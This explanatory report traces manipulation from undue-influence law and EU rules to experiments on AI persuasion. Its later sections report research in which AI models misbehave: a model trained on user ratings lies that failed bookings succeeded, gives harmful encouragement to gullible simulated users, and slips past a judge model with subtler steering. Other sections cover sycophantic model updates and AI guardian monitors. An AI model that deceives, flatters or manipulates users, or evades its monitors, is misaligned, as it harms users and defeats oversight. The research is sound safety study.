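Critics complain that nobody can say in advance which bargains a court will undo. Lord Nicholls admitted that it was impossible to define undue influence precisely, because people gain and use influence in too many ways. More than a century after Allcard's case, a later English judge, Sir Martin Nourse, remarked on "continuing misconceptions" about when courts set gifts aside. The usual reply is that a precise definition would show exploiters how to avoid it. Courts can also offer certainty where the same kind of transaction happens thousands of times a year, as the House of Lords did by giving the banks a list of steps.

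Unconscionability is more open to the charge of paternalism than undue influence is. The American legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in 1975 that a clause like the furniture shop's may be the only security a poor customer can offer. If judges refuse to enforce it, the shop may raise its prices or stop giving her credit. This is a good argument for allowing the clause when the customer understands it, but a weaker one for hiding it in small print. Undue influence interferes less with choice, in theory, because the judge asks whether the decision was really the claimant's. Lord Nicholls insisted that a wife may make an unwise guarantee and that her solicitor has no general right to veto it. *Thorne* is harder to defend in this way, because Thorne knew the agreement was bad and preferred it to losing the marriage.

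For victims of manipulation, the most damaging criticism is that relief comes late and only to people who sue. Allcard waited too long, and Thorne, who signed in 2007, didn't win until 2017. Someone who still trusts the person who took her money, or doesn't accept that he defrauded her, won't sue. Even someone who wins may find the money gone. A ruling that changes what banks do can protect people who never go to court, but a small firm or a relative is unlikely to have read it.

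### Rules against the practice itself

A regulator can act earlier because it does not have to wait for a particular victim to complain. The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices contains both general tests and a list of banned sales tactics. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, would keep both.

Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the tests. A practice is unfair if it falls short of the care expected of an honest trader and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's decisions. It can be misleading even if every stated fact is correct. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's choice. In the directive, undue influence means using a position of power to put pressure on a consumer. This is narrower than the English doctrine,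 which can also cover a trusted adviser who applies no pressure.

The "average consumer" is fairly well informed and careful, so a practice that works only on unusually trusting people might be lawful. But if a trader could foresee that a practice would mainly affect a vulnerable group, regulators judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, but it did not treat offering a loan together with unrelated insurance as automatically unfair.

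### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to risk and bans a few uses completely. Two bans in Article 5 concern manipulation. The Act's original bans took effect in February 2025, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It bans them if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Under both provisions, the distortion can be either the system's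 objective or its effect, so a company can breach them without intending to distort anyone's choices.

The Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, are not binding but indicate how it reads the law. Under them, ordinary persuasion stays legal if it is transparent and respects people's freedom to choose. Their examples of exploitation include a system that targets older people with deceptive personalised offers, and one that uses postcodes to aim predatory loans at people in financial trouble. The guidelines do not count loneliness as a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone can be lonely. A system that exploited it would have to fall under the ban on manipulative techniques instead. This leaves a gap in the provision on vulnerability, since loneliness is one of the things workers in romance-baiting scams look for.

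Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No penalty under the manipulation provisions appears to have been published by the end of 2026. The Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but its questions to AI developers were about safety, copyright and training data. National authorities enforce the bans for most other AI systems. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, and that the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta the same day under a different law.

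### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would apply directly in every EU member state, and the Commission could itself fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches. Consumers could still bring their own claims. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the Act would ban 52 practices in all circumstances. Ten of these are dark patterns, website or app designs that deceive or manipulate users, for example by falsely claiming that a product has nearly sold out. Some products with features that encourage compulsive use, including simulated relationships, would have to let people switch those features off.

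The 2005 directive lists infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. The proposal adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which would cover someone in Odorizzi's state. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. They object that the Commission could update only the digital part of the list of banned practices, and they leave open whether the proposal deals adequately with AI agents and personalised prices.

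A trader's knowledge also matters when prices are personalised. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would stop a trader from using profiling to set prices in a way likely to harm a vulnerable consumer only if the trader knew with reasonable certainty that she was vulnerable. The trader would have no duty to collect more data to find out. A company whose software charges more to people who behave as though they are desperate might therefore be safer if nobody there labels them as vulnerable. The blog adds that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising does not contain one.

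The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal and may change any of this. The rules would start to apply 12 months after the Act came into force.

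## Do AI systems out-persuade skilled humans, and does knowing the user help them?

The EU bans manipulative AI on the assumption that an AI system can change what people decide. Researchers have begun to compare how well AI and skilled people do this. Nearly all of their experiments use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some vary the user model, which is what the system stores or infers about the person it is talking to.

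An AI can be persuasive without knowing much about its user. Workers in scam compounds carried out most of a fraud by pasting from scripts, so an experiment in which an AI persuades people doesn't show that the AI understood them.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with people who persuade for a living or for sport. The revised version of November 2026 covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale. They then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

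Some of the human persuaders were laypeople, and others had won a four-round online persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had competed at world championships, and each held about five practice conversations before the experiment. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of roughly 10,000 conversations. They received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour. The experts also competed for £1,000 cash bonuses.

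AI still moved people 8.2 points further than laypeople did, 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than canvassers. The gap with debaters was 6.0 points when they were compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment. Canvassers moved people 6.9 points more than the control conversation did, so the AI had nearly twice their effect.

None of the human persuaders outdid the AI, and in these text chats they differed surprisingly little from others in their own group. Someone more persuasive than about five-sixths of their group would have moved people only about 0.7 points further than its average member.

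### Why the AI won

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It moved people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI.

The debaters in that experiment had a new coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They finished 4.1 points behind the unrestricted AI, which put them level with the restricted AI. The restricted AI may still have been slightly better than debaters without coaching, but the two never competed in the same experiment.

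If the AI had been winning mainly by reading people better, it should probably have kept some of its lead over the coached debaters when restricted to short messages, since a short message can still be tailored to its reader. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI led because it gave more information. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

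This is only an association, because nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant. It has several possible explanations. Each claim might persuade a little, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A persuader who makes 37 claims is also more likely to make one that appeals to the particular listener, much as a psychic who guesses enough facts will find one that fits. If that is the explanation, the AI needs less insight into its listener because it can try more arguments.

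Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate ones were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Hearing 37 claims in 14 minutes, more than two a minute, leaves people little time to compare any of them with what they already know.

Paying attention to the other person did not give the humans an obvious advantage either. In 71 percent of their conversations, they said they relied more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But this is weaker evidence than the test of the restricted AI, because the persuaders chose and reported their own approach.

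The rules slowed the humans in ways real fraudsters would avoid. Nobody could paste text, which workers in scam compounds do, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. A fraudster with a script and a chatbot may already have much of the AI's advantage.

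### Donations, fading effects and untested persuaders

The fourth experiment measured donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of nearly 15 pence is much more certain.

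The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who re-rated the policies, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

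This fading does little to protect people from fraud, because the target has to stay convinced only until the payment goes through. A bank also couldn't assume that the effect would wear off during a three-day hold on the payment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36 to 42 percent of one model's immediate effect remained after a month.

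We also don't know how AI would do against many other kinds of persuader. According to the expert comparison, experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people it tested. So might a friend or a doctor whom the listener already trusts. The experiments did not include fraudsters. All the conversations were in writing, whereas a seller in somebody's living room can also get a signature by refusing to leave. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, while most people who get a text from a stranger can ignore it.

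### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment that came closer than a 14-minute policy discussion to the weeks of daily messages in a romance-baiting scam. The 22 participants each texted with two partners, a university staff member and an AI, and believed both were human. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app.

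Forty-six percent did so for the AI and 18 percent for the human, or about ten people compared with four. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI and a stronger connection with it. They rated the AI as more reliable too, but that difference could be due to chance.

The study had so few participants that the gap in app installations was only about six people. The human partner also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, each with a different reason, so some participants may have preferred the tool. The human partners had six hours of training and took part during their ordinary working hours, whereas real scam workers have months of practice and face violence if they fail. The experiment suggests that an AI can build trust at least as well as a lightly trained beginner, but not that it would beat a professional.

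It also can't show whether an AI would hold a stranger's interest, because participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Still, most of them did more than they had to with the AI. They sent it 70 to 80 percent of all their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive."

The AI kept daily summaries of its conversations, so it had a model of each user. But its memory was unreliable: it sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and people readily accepted an excuse about being forgetful. One participant said the AI had made him feel "heard and understood." Its constant attention may have mattered more than what it remembered, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because every participant got the same AI with the same memory system.

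### Does personal data make an AI more persuasive?

To isolate the effect of knowing the user, researchers have to compare the same AI with and without that knowledge. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), with 900 people in ten-minute online debates. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced. Some of the opponents, human and AI, saw six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

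| Opponent | Change in the odds that the participant moved towards the opponent's side | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Human without personal data | Baseline | |
| Human with personal data | 16% lower | Yes |
| GPT-4 without personal data | 22% higher | Yes |
| GPT-4 with personal data | 81% higher | Very unlikely |

Personal data may have made GPT-4 much more persuasive, or it may not have helped at all. GPT-4 clearly beat the human baseline only when it had the data, but that result compares both versions of GPT-4 with humans instead of with each other. The original article did report a direct comparison that favoured the version with personal data, but it contained a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the odds were 49 percent higher with the data than without, with a plausible range from 3 percent lower to 128 percent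 higher.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study gives a much more precise answer for political opinions. Its three experiments had 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

- They gave the model the person's starting opinion and her own explanation of it.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party.
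- They used the same information to choose the most promising of several possible replies.

Taken together, these methods made the AI 0.43 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, and no single method added more than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. Each extra factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so knowing the person's opinions and background added roughly as much as one or two more claims.

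The two studies' results are compatible, because the range in the smaller one is wide enough to include a very small benefit. The benefit might be small because an AI without a profile can learn some of the most useful facts during the conversation. Conversations in the larger study averaged seven turns, and people who disagree with an AI will usually tell it why. If so, the experiment measured the benefit of knowing those facts a few minutes earlier.

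Tailoring also helps only if people respond differently to the same argument. If the argument that works best on a young Conservative also works best on an elderly socialist, knowing which of them it is talking to doesn't help the persuader choose an argument.

Other experiments have produced mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews some of them, notes that messages fitted to people's personality or values can outperform generic ones, but that other large studies found tailoring had little advantage over a strong generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic groups, but warned that they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it. Newer models might do better.

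*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Messages written for the reader's own demographic group raised more money than generic ones in only one study. Messages written for the wrong group consistently did worse than generic ones.

This matters for traits that an AI infers instead of being told. Salvi and colleagues cite research in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, Reddit and Twitter posts, and pictures people liked on Flickr. Such inferences are sometimes wrong, and even models given people's own answers gained less than a point in the large political study. If inferred traits make an AI much more persuasive, it is probably because they cover things people wouldn't put in a questionnaire.

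The most valuable use of personal information in fraud may be choosing whom to target, when, and with what story, which none of these experiments tested. The researchers chose the topic and then measured whether data improved the argument. The callers in the missing-cat case used one fact to decide whom to ring, when to ring and what to say had happened. Knowing about the cats presumably did little to improve the wording of the call, but the callers would not have rung without it. An AI could gain a lot by searching a million posts for people in a similar position, even if tailoring arguments to them barely works.

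### A chatbot in a bookshop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested AI sales conversations with a small stake by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored" and promoted those books in different ways. Afterwards they asked readers whether they had noticed any steering, and towards which books. The detection score in the table is the share of a reader's guesses that were correct, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

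| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

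The labels and the warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This fits the weak results of many fraud warnings, but readers may also have thought that a sponsored book could still be good. They were right, because the sponsored books were selected at random. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored and offered everyone a second chance to take $1 instead, only about 5 percent of the readers in the persuasion groups gave up their book.

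The chatbot didn't need a detailed user model for this. It had the advantages of controlling the setting, because it chose and described the books, and of concealing its aims, because the reader assumed it was trying to help. The experiment shows that a persuasive chatbot sells more than a search page, but without a human bookseller for comparison, it doesn't show that a chatbot sells more than a person.

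### A developer tests its own model for manipulation

Some AI companies now test their models for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an investment between two invented funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. One version of the AI had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Another had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

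In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8 percent of the second version's. Yet the two versions changed people's opinions about equally well, and both did better than the cards. In the investment task, both versions persuaded more people than the cards did to stake bonus money on their chosen portfolio. The manipulative version did better on one of the four measures. The AI was weakest on supplements, where the version without the tactics was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

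So the number of manipulative tactics in a conversation is a poor guide to how persuasive it is, as it was on the police tapes of telephone fraudsters. A company that trained its model not to use guilt or false urgency might make it more honest without making it less persuasive. Indian participants responded differently from those in other countries on nearly every comparison. Google was testing its own product, but the results are not especially flattering to it.

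### What happens when the AI remembers you

To test the effect of memory, another Google DeepMind team (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*) had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's received no information about them.

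People rated both informed versions as much more personal, but this did not make them feel closer to the AI. Over the week, people in every group came to feel closer to the AI and to see it as more competent and useful, at about the same rate across groups. Most of the change therefore came from talking to it repeatedly rather than from being remembered.

The AI's memory may have had smaller effects. People revealed more personal details as the week went on, and the number rose faster in the group whose AI remembered them. This resembles a psychic's client starting to confide, though on a much smaller scale. In a final task, the same group accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions but no more of its impossible ones. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, so they need to be replicated.

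At first, people in both informed groups were less willing to follow the AI's advice than the control group was. The researchers suggest that people may find an AI presumptuous if it seems to know them too soon. But the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to be personal may have put people off.

After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before, which matters for guardians such as friends and relatives. People whose AI had the questionnaire profile did not show this drop with friends and experts. Nobody had tried to isolate the participants, as a fraudster would, and the study doesn't show whether the drop lasted.

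### How much the experiments say about long relationships

No experiment here followed anybody for as long as a romance-baiting scam can last, and most of them consisted of separate, short conversations.

| Experiment | Contact with the AI | Did researchers vary what it knew about the user? | What remains unknown about a longer relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, against experts | About 14 minutes on each policy | No | Whether repeated conversations add up or lose their effect |
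| Gressel and colleagues | Seven days | No | Whether the trust would survive a request for money |
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | About ten minutes | Yes, with six facts | Whether months of confidences are worth more than a form |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, politics | About nine minutes | Yes, with opinions and background | Whether an AI could learn which approaches work on one person |
| Salvi and colleagues, bookshop | One choice of book | No | Whether customers come to trust or avoid a shop that steers them |
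| Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation | At least five exchanges | No | Whether guilt and pressure eventually drive people away |
| Akbulut and colleagues, advice | Five days | Yes, with memory or a questionnaire | What memory adds when the AI has something to sell |

An AI's model of a user could become more useful over a long relationship, because the AI could record how that person reacts to each attempt instead of relying on her age or politics. *MERIT* (2026) describes a design for an AI that would persuade the same person over several years, though a design isn't evidence that such an AI would work. The AI would keep separate records of past conversations, how trusting and receptive the person currently was, which strategies had worked on her, and what concessions had been made in earlier negotiations. Boiler-room callers kept cruder records of this kind in the notes they wrote for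 one another on their open sheets.

Feeling close to a chatbot doesn't necessarily lead people to pay either. According to *Sensed but Not Told*, recent experiments varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about charity. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but did not consistently change what they decided to give.

A better test would run for months and compare how well an AI with a memory, the same AI without one, and experienced salespeople sell a real product to different groups of participants. Researchers could probably get permission for that, but they could not get it for the version closest to fraud, in which the AI befriends someone over three months and then asks for her savings.

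## Which lessons from human manipulators hold for AI systems?

A romance scammer who has a chatbot handle his daily messages still needs the target to send money, so her bank can still hold the payment and her brother can still ask who it is for. The harder case is an assistant that someone uses every day for recipes, tax forms and advice about her marriage. Its developer may never have meant it to deceive anyone, and there may be no payment for a bank to stop.

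| | Human manipulator | AI system | What this does to a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Wants money or a sale. | Follows an operator's instructions, or repeats what training rewarded. | Asking who profits may not expose an assistant that merely flatters. |
| Cost per conversation | Hours of somebody's work. | Almost nothing. | Scambaiting stops hurting, and unpromising targets are no longer safe. |
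| Memory | His own, plus notes. | Whatever the developer stores. | The user can often switch it off. |
| Fatigue | Tires and makes mistakes. | Doesn't tire. | Nobody can outlast it. |
| Simultaneous targets | A few. | Millions. | One fault can harm many people, and one repair can protect them. |
| Legitimate use | None in a fraud, some in selling. | Most of what people use it for. | Hanging up for good costs the user something. |
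| Testing and logging | Disappears, leaving few records. | A developer can log it, rerun it and withdraw it. | Auditors can look for manipulation before anyone complains. |

The last row helps only people who use a known company's product, because a fraudster who runs an openly available model on his own computers won't let auditors in.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

An AI system has no personal wealth to increase, and it may be unclear what, if anything, it wants. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) avoid part of this problem by asking what training rewards. In their terms, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. If a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings and flattery raises them, training will favour flattery, even if nobody at the company wants that.

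Clients' approval shaped the young Hyman's palm readings in much the same way. He was sincere, so a client looking for a dishonest motive would not have found one.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this kind of training could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

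1. The model talks to a large number of simulated users.
2. A second language model plays the users and rates the replies.
3. The researchers mark especially well-rated conversations as thumbs up and especially badly rated ones as thumbs down.
4. They adjust the model to make replies of the first sort more likely and replies of the second sort less likely.

In one setting, users asked a model for help with a booking, the booking failed, and they could not see the error message. They rated the model badly when it mentioned the failure. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk people out of the trip. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded it for encouraging the urge. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training.

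Few real users would react like this, so Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users "gameable", meaning they rated harmful encouragement highly. The others preferred sound advice. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the gameable users and behaved well with nearly everyone else.

Herley's rule for fraudsters helps explain this result. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point with a gameable user and loses one with anybody else. Encouragement then raises the model's expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2 percent of users are gameable, the odds against any one user being gameable are 49 to 1, so the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. In the experiment, the clues were background descriptions, written by a language model, that made the gameable users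 sound gullible or dependent on the therapist and the rest sound independent. The researchers report that other consistent differences between the groups also worked as clues.

Real users are harder to sort than simulated ones. The simulated conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They call one setting unrealistic because users who took up a harmful habit on the model's advice had a good experience and rated it well. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation without anyone asking for it, but not how often this happens in real products.

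### From simulated users to real ones

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, that is, more prone to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first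 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

As in the simulated experiment, user ratings probably pushed the model in a harmful direction. But several things had changed at once, and the explanation is the company's own early assessment, which doesn't show that the model picked out susceptible people.

Newer research suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before training on preferences between answers, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. That stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Much of the sycophancy seems to come from the text and example conversations that developers choose for earlier stages.

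Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the preferences themselves. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction. In three collections of human judgements, people leaned only slightly towards the more agreeable answer. But when users of a public comparison site chose between replies to mistaken moral or personal claims, they preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by a worrying 23 percentage points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, people leaned 2 points the other way.

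The same researchers then tested 14 AI models and found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different invented person also raised it, so part of the effect came from having personal context rather than from knowing this particular user. The users were synthetic, and the study measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone believed it.

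*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real users. Its lead authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers used software to search 1.5 million Claude conversations, without reading them individually, for cases where Claude could give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but a service with 10 million conversations a day could still have thousands of such cases daily.

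The AI rarely invented things outright. More often, users asked it to confirm a suspicion or judge a partner, it did so, and they built on the answer. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. These ratings can't show whether users would have liked a better answer even more. In a test with invented prompts, Anthropic's preference model, which scores replies during training, neither discouraged nor strongly encouraged such answers. So the raw ratings create the incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated, but developers don't have to train models on unfiltered ratings.

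### Labels that say "AI"

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether forewarning people that a message comes from an AI makes it less persuasive. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The labels made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded people.

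Other experiments have found that labelling text as AI-written does affect readers. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that people are often more sceptical of text when they know an AI wrote it. In one experiment, arguments labelled as AI-written were significantly less persuasive than identical ones credited to humans. In another, readers thought the AI source was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The effect may depend on the subject and on which human is credited with the comparison text.

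An AI label identifies what wrote a message, but persuasion knowledge also requires some idea of what the writer wants. The label adds nothing for someone who opened a chatbot on purpose. It would help the target of a romance scam much more, because it would reveal that the girlfriend is not a real person. The scammer is very unlikely to add the label, but a messaging platform that detected the AI could. Disclosing a commercial aim seems more relevant than disclosing the technology, although the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment had no clear effect on what readers chose.

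### Spotting tactics when the persuader uses facts

Lessons about fraud teach people to notice urgency, fear and flattery, and some users do notice flattery from an AI. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users who noticed it stopped conversing with the system and used it only for practical tasks. Many suspected the company of trying to keep them engaged. We can't tell from their comments how many other people enjoyed the flattery without noticing it.

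Spotting manipulative tactics helps less against an AI that persuades by making many factual claims. Gemini changed opinions on public policy about as well when it used little guilt and false urgency as when it used more. The AI that beat the debaters made claims faster than anyone could check them.

Knowing the subject may help a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

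Users can test an AI by having the same conversation again, which wouldn't work with a con artist, who would remember the first one and become suspicious. In one test, Yang and colleagues took quarrels that people had described online, retold each from the other person's side, and checked whether the model told both people they were in the right. Someone who has just heard from an AI that her sister is "toxic" could do the same by writing as the sister in a new chat with the memory switched off. If the AI now takes the sister's side, its first verdict was worth very little.

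### Slowing down the persuader

Friction usually slows the target's payment, but it can also slow the persuader. Limiting the AI to short messages at human speed eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, but most of its effect remained. In that experiment, the unrestricted AI moved opinions by about 14 points compared with the control conversation, and the restricted AI moved them by nearly 10.

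Such a limit would get in the way when people want long, fast answers, such as help with a tax form, and most conversations have nothing to do with persuasion. A developer might impose it only when the AI is selling something or asking for donations, but a fraudster with his own copy of a model would ignore it.

Delaying a payment doesn't depend on the persuader's cooperation, so it carries over better to AI systems. But an AI can keep talking to the target throughout the delay, while a human scammer has other people to write to, so a three-day hold is more useful if someone else speaks to the target during it. A payment hold doesn't protect someone who quits her job or sends an angry message on an assistant's advice. Sharma and colleagues found roughly 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. Waiting overnight might have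 prevented some of these, but the senders would have had to impose that delay themselves.

### Another AI as guardian

The husband in the missing-cat case helped because he was outside the conversation and rang the police. Not everyone has someone like that. Sharma and colleagues estimated that in about a quarter of Claude conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance on the AI, the person's other sources of support had collapsed. An AI guardian could read along at any hour for very little money, and the fraudster could not tire it out or make it fond of him.

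Williams and colleagues tried something close to this during training. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the conversations and removed the harmful ones before the model being trained could learn from them. It recognised most open encouragement of drugs and violence but was much worse at recognising subtle steering. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead. Harmful behaviour persisted in the other settings too, because the model could learn it from borderline conversations that the judge let through.

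Even an accurate guardian would raise many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is seriously harmful and the guardian judges 92 percent of both harmful and harmless conversations correctly, which is about how often Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automatic grader agreed with people on a different task. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 92 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 7,992 others, so only about one alarm in 88 would be real. Users would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The guardian would work better if it warned users only before a large payment or another step that is hard to undo, because it would have fewer conversations to judge and an interruption would be easier to justify.

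The guardian also needs facts from outside the chat, because the scammer's messages give it only the evidence the target already has. It should be able to look up the investment site or find the vet's real number. It would also be safer if it came from a different company and weren't trained on the user's ratings. Otherwise it will have an incentive to tell her that everything is fine.

### What auditors can and can't find

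Developers can inspect far more conversations than any police force investigating telephone fraud could. But Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders need the owner's permission to study a deployed system, and owners rarely give it when the results might embarrass them.

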